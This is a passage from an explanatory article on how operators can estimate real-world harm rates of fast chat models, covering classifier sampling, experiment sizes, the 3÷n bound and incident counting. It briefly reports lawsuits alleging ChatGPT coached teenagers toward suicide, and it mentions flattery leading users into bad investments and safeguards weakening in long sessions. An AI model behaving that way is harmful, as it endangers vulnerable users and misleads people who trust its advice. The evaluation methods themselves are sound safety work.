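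People or a careful model can reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of the flagged messages. If reviewers confirm 20% of the flags, the classifier has found real cases in 0.05% of messages, and dividing that by its recall gives a true share of about 0.06%. The recall must still be estimated, and an estimate based on obvious test cases will be too high. Particle News notes a related weakness in OpenAI's figures, since the company designed its own detection benchmarks and hasn't fully disclosed its methods.

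OpenAI's May and August cards for its fast models give no real-world rate for any subject. For most other harms, outsiders have only test scores or relative improvements. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that, on difficult financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Those are large improvements, but they can't be used to calculate how many people received wrong medical advice.

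| Harm from a fast model | What OpenAI's May and August cards give | Real-world estimate still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies about self-harm | Scores on hard and simulated conversations | Share of ordinary conversations that the model handles badly |
| Help with biological weapons | Scores for the models, and for three of them with monitors | Number of attempts, and of successful ones |
| Wrong medical, legal or financial answers | Error rates on difficult prompts | Errors in ordinary use, and how often people act on them |
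| Unhealthy dependence among teenagers | Scores on hard cases | Number of teenagers affected |
| Flattery and bad personal advice | No separate score | Nearly everything |

The gap is even wider for products that developers build themselves, because OpenAI's prevalence figure describes ChatGPT, and a homework helper or a bank's phone line will attract different people with different problems. The share of conversations about self-harm could easily be several times higher in a product for teenagers than in ChatGPT, and it might be almost zero in a code editor.

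### Testing on ordinary traffic

An operator can avoid part of this arithmetic by testing on real traffic, where hard and easy cases occur in their natural proportions. In its online experiments, OpenAI gives a new model to some users and compares its replies with the old model's. These experiments also include the safeguards that the offline tests leave out.

Such an experiment has to be very large to detect a rare harm. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on self-harm and the old model handles 1% of those badly, which makes one bad conversation in 100,000. The experiment needs roughly 750,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate. It needs more than 40 million with each to detect a 20% increase. ChatGPT has enough traffic to detect either change, but a support chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day would need about five months to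 detect the tripling.

OpenAI doesn't report the size of its August experiments, so it is hard to know how reassuring they are. A tripling among real users would probably have shown up in even a modest experiment at ChatGPT's scale, but a smaller increase could have gone unnoticed. The offline drop and the online result can both be right. The simulated users push the model harder than most people do, and the new model may be worse only under that kind of pressure. In that case the average user is unaffected, but the few who push that hard get worse replies, and some of them may be the people most at risk.

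In May, OpenAI reported the same kind of mismatch for GPT-5.5 Instant and promised to investigate it after launch. In the August card, OpenAI repeats the promise but gives no result. It could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing the number of conversations and the range of increases that the experiment could rule out.

Smaller operators can learn much more by testing only the relevant conversations. A sensitive classifier picks out past conversations that may involve self-harm, both models write the next reply to each, and a blinded grader compares the two replies. Under the same assumptions, about 750 conversations that do involve self-harm are enough to detect a tripling. OpenAI used a similar method when it let Astra take the last turn in its employees' past Codex tasks. The method tests only one reply at a time, because the person in the old conversation was responding to the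 old model. It can't show whether the new model's earlier replies would have made the conversation go worse. Simulated conversations can test this, so the two methods work best together.

### What a clean result proves

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple upper limit:

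highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

A thousand clean answers show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such requests is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, an operator needs 30,000 clean answers.

For example, GPT-5.5 Instant had a perfect score on hate in the August card, but if the set has 57 conversations, as the scores suggest, the true failure rate on such cases could still have been as high as 5%. The June update then scored 0.965, which fits two failures in 57. The difference is small enough that both versions could be equally safe.

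A common mistake is to count 20 runs of the same 57 prompts as 1,140 independent tries. This makes the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers too low, because a model that handles a prompt well once will usually do so again. Ignoring the unsafe answers that the grader misses is another common mistake that makes the limit too low. If the grader recognises only 80% of unsafe answers, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × n), and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 37,500 answers with none flagged as unsafe.

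The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Thirty thousand clean answers to ordinary questions would prove very little about jailbreaks, since an attacker doesn't choose requests at random.

### Incidents and lawsuits

Incidents can reveal harms that nobody thought to test. *OpenAI ChatGPT update designed to put teen safety first* (2025) reports that several wrongful-death lawsuits allege ChatGPT coached teenagers to take their own lives or didn't respond appropriately to their suicidal feelings. OpenAI has denied the allegations in one case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general have also opened investigations.

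Such lawsuits are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Most people who are harmed never sue, families may not know about the conversations, and courts can take years to decide what a chatbot contributed to a death. The cases also concern older models. A rise or fall in the number of lawsuits wouldn't show whether GPT-6 Luna is more or less safe.

The allegations are better evidence about what to test. They concern people who kept returning to the same product in distress, and a test of single replies would miss much of what happened to them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long sessions. In August 2026 it removed the daily limit on free text chats, and The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* noted that lawsuits had blamed excessive chatbot use for harm to vulnerable users. Without the limit, a person in crisis can spend more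 hours with the fast model, so the number of bad replies could rise even if the failure rate per reply stayed the same. An operator who changes a usage limit should therefore redo the estimate.

Operators can learn more from their own incidents, provided that they find them in two separate ways. Suppose users report 40 harmful replies in a month, and a classifier that reviews replies after delivery finds 60. Twelve appear on both lists. The classifier found 30% of the replies that users reported (12 of 40). If it found 30% of all harmful replies, there were 200 in total:

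estimated total = 40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different replies, so about 112 went unnoticed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking the fish in a first catch and counting how many of them appear in a second.

The estimate is usually too low because users and classifiers both tend to notice the most blatant cases, which inflates the overlap between the two lists. The method also fails for harms that users rarely recognise. A user flattered into a bad investment may be pleased with the conversation and have no reason to report it, and most operators have no classifier for flattery. Both lists are then nearly empty and contain too few cases for a useful estimate.
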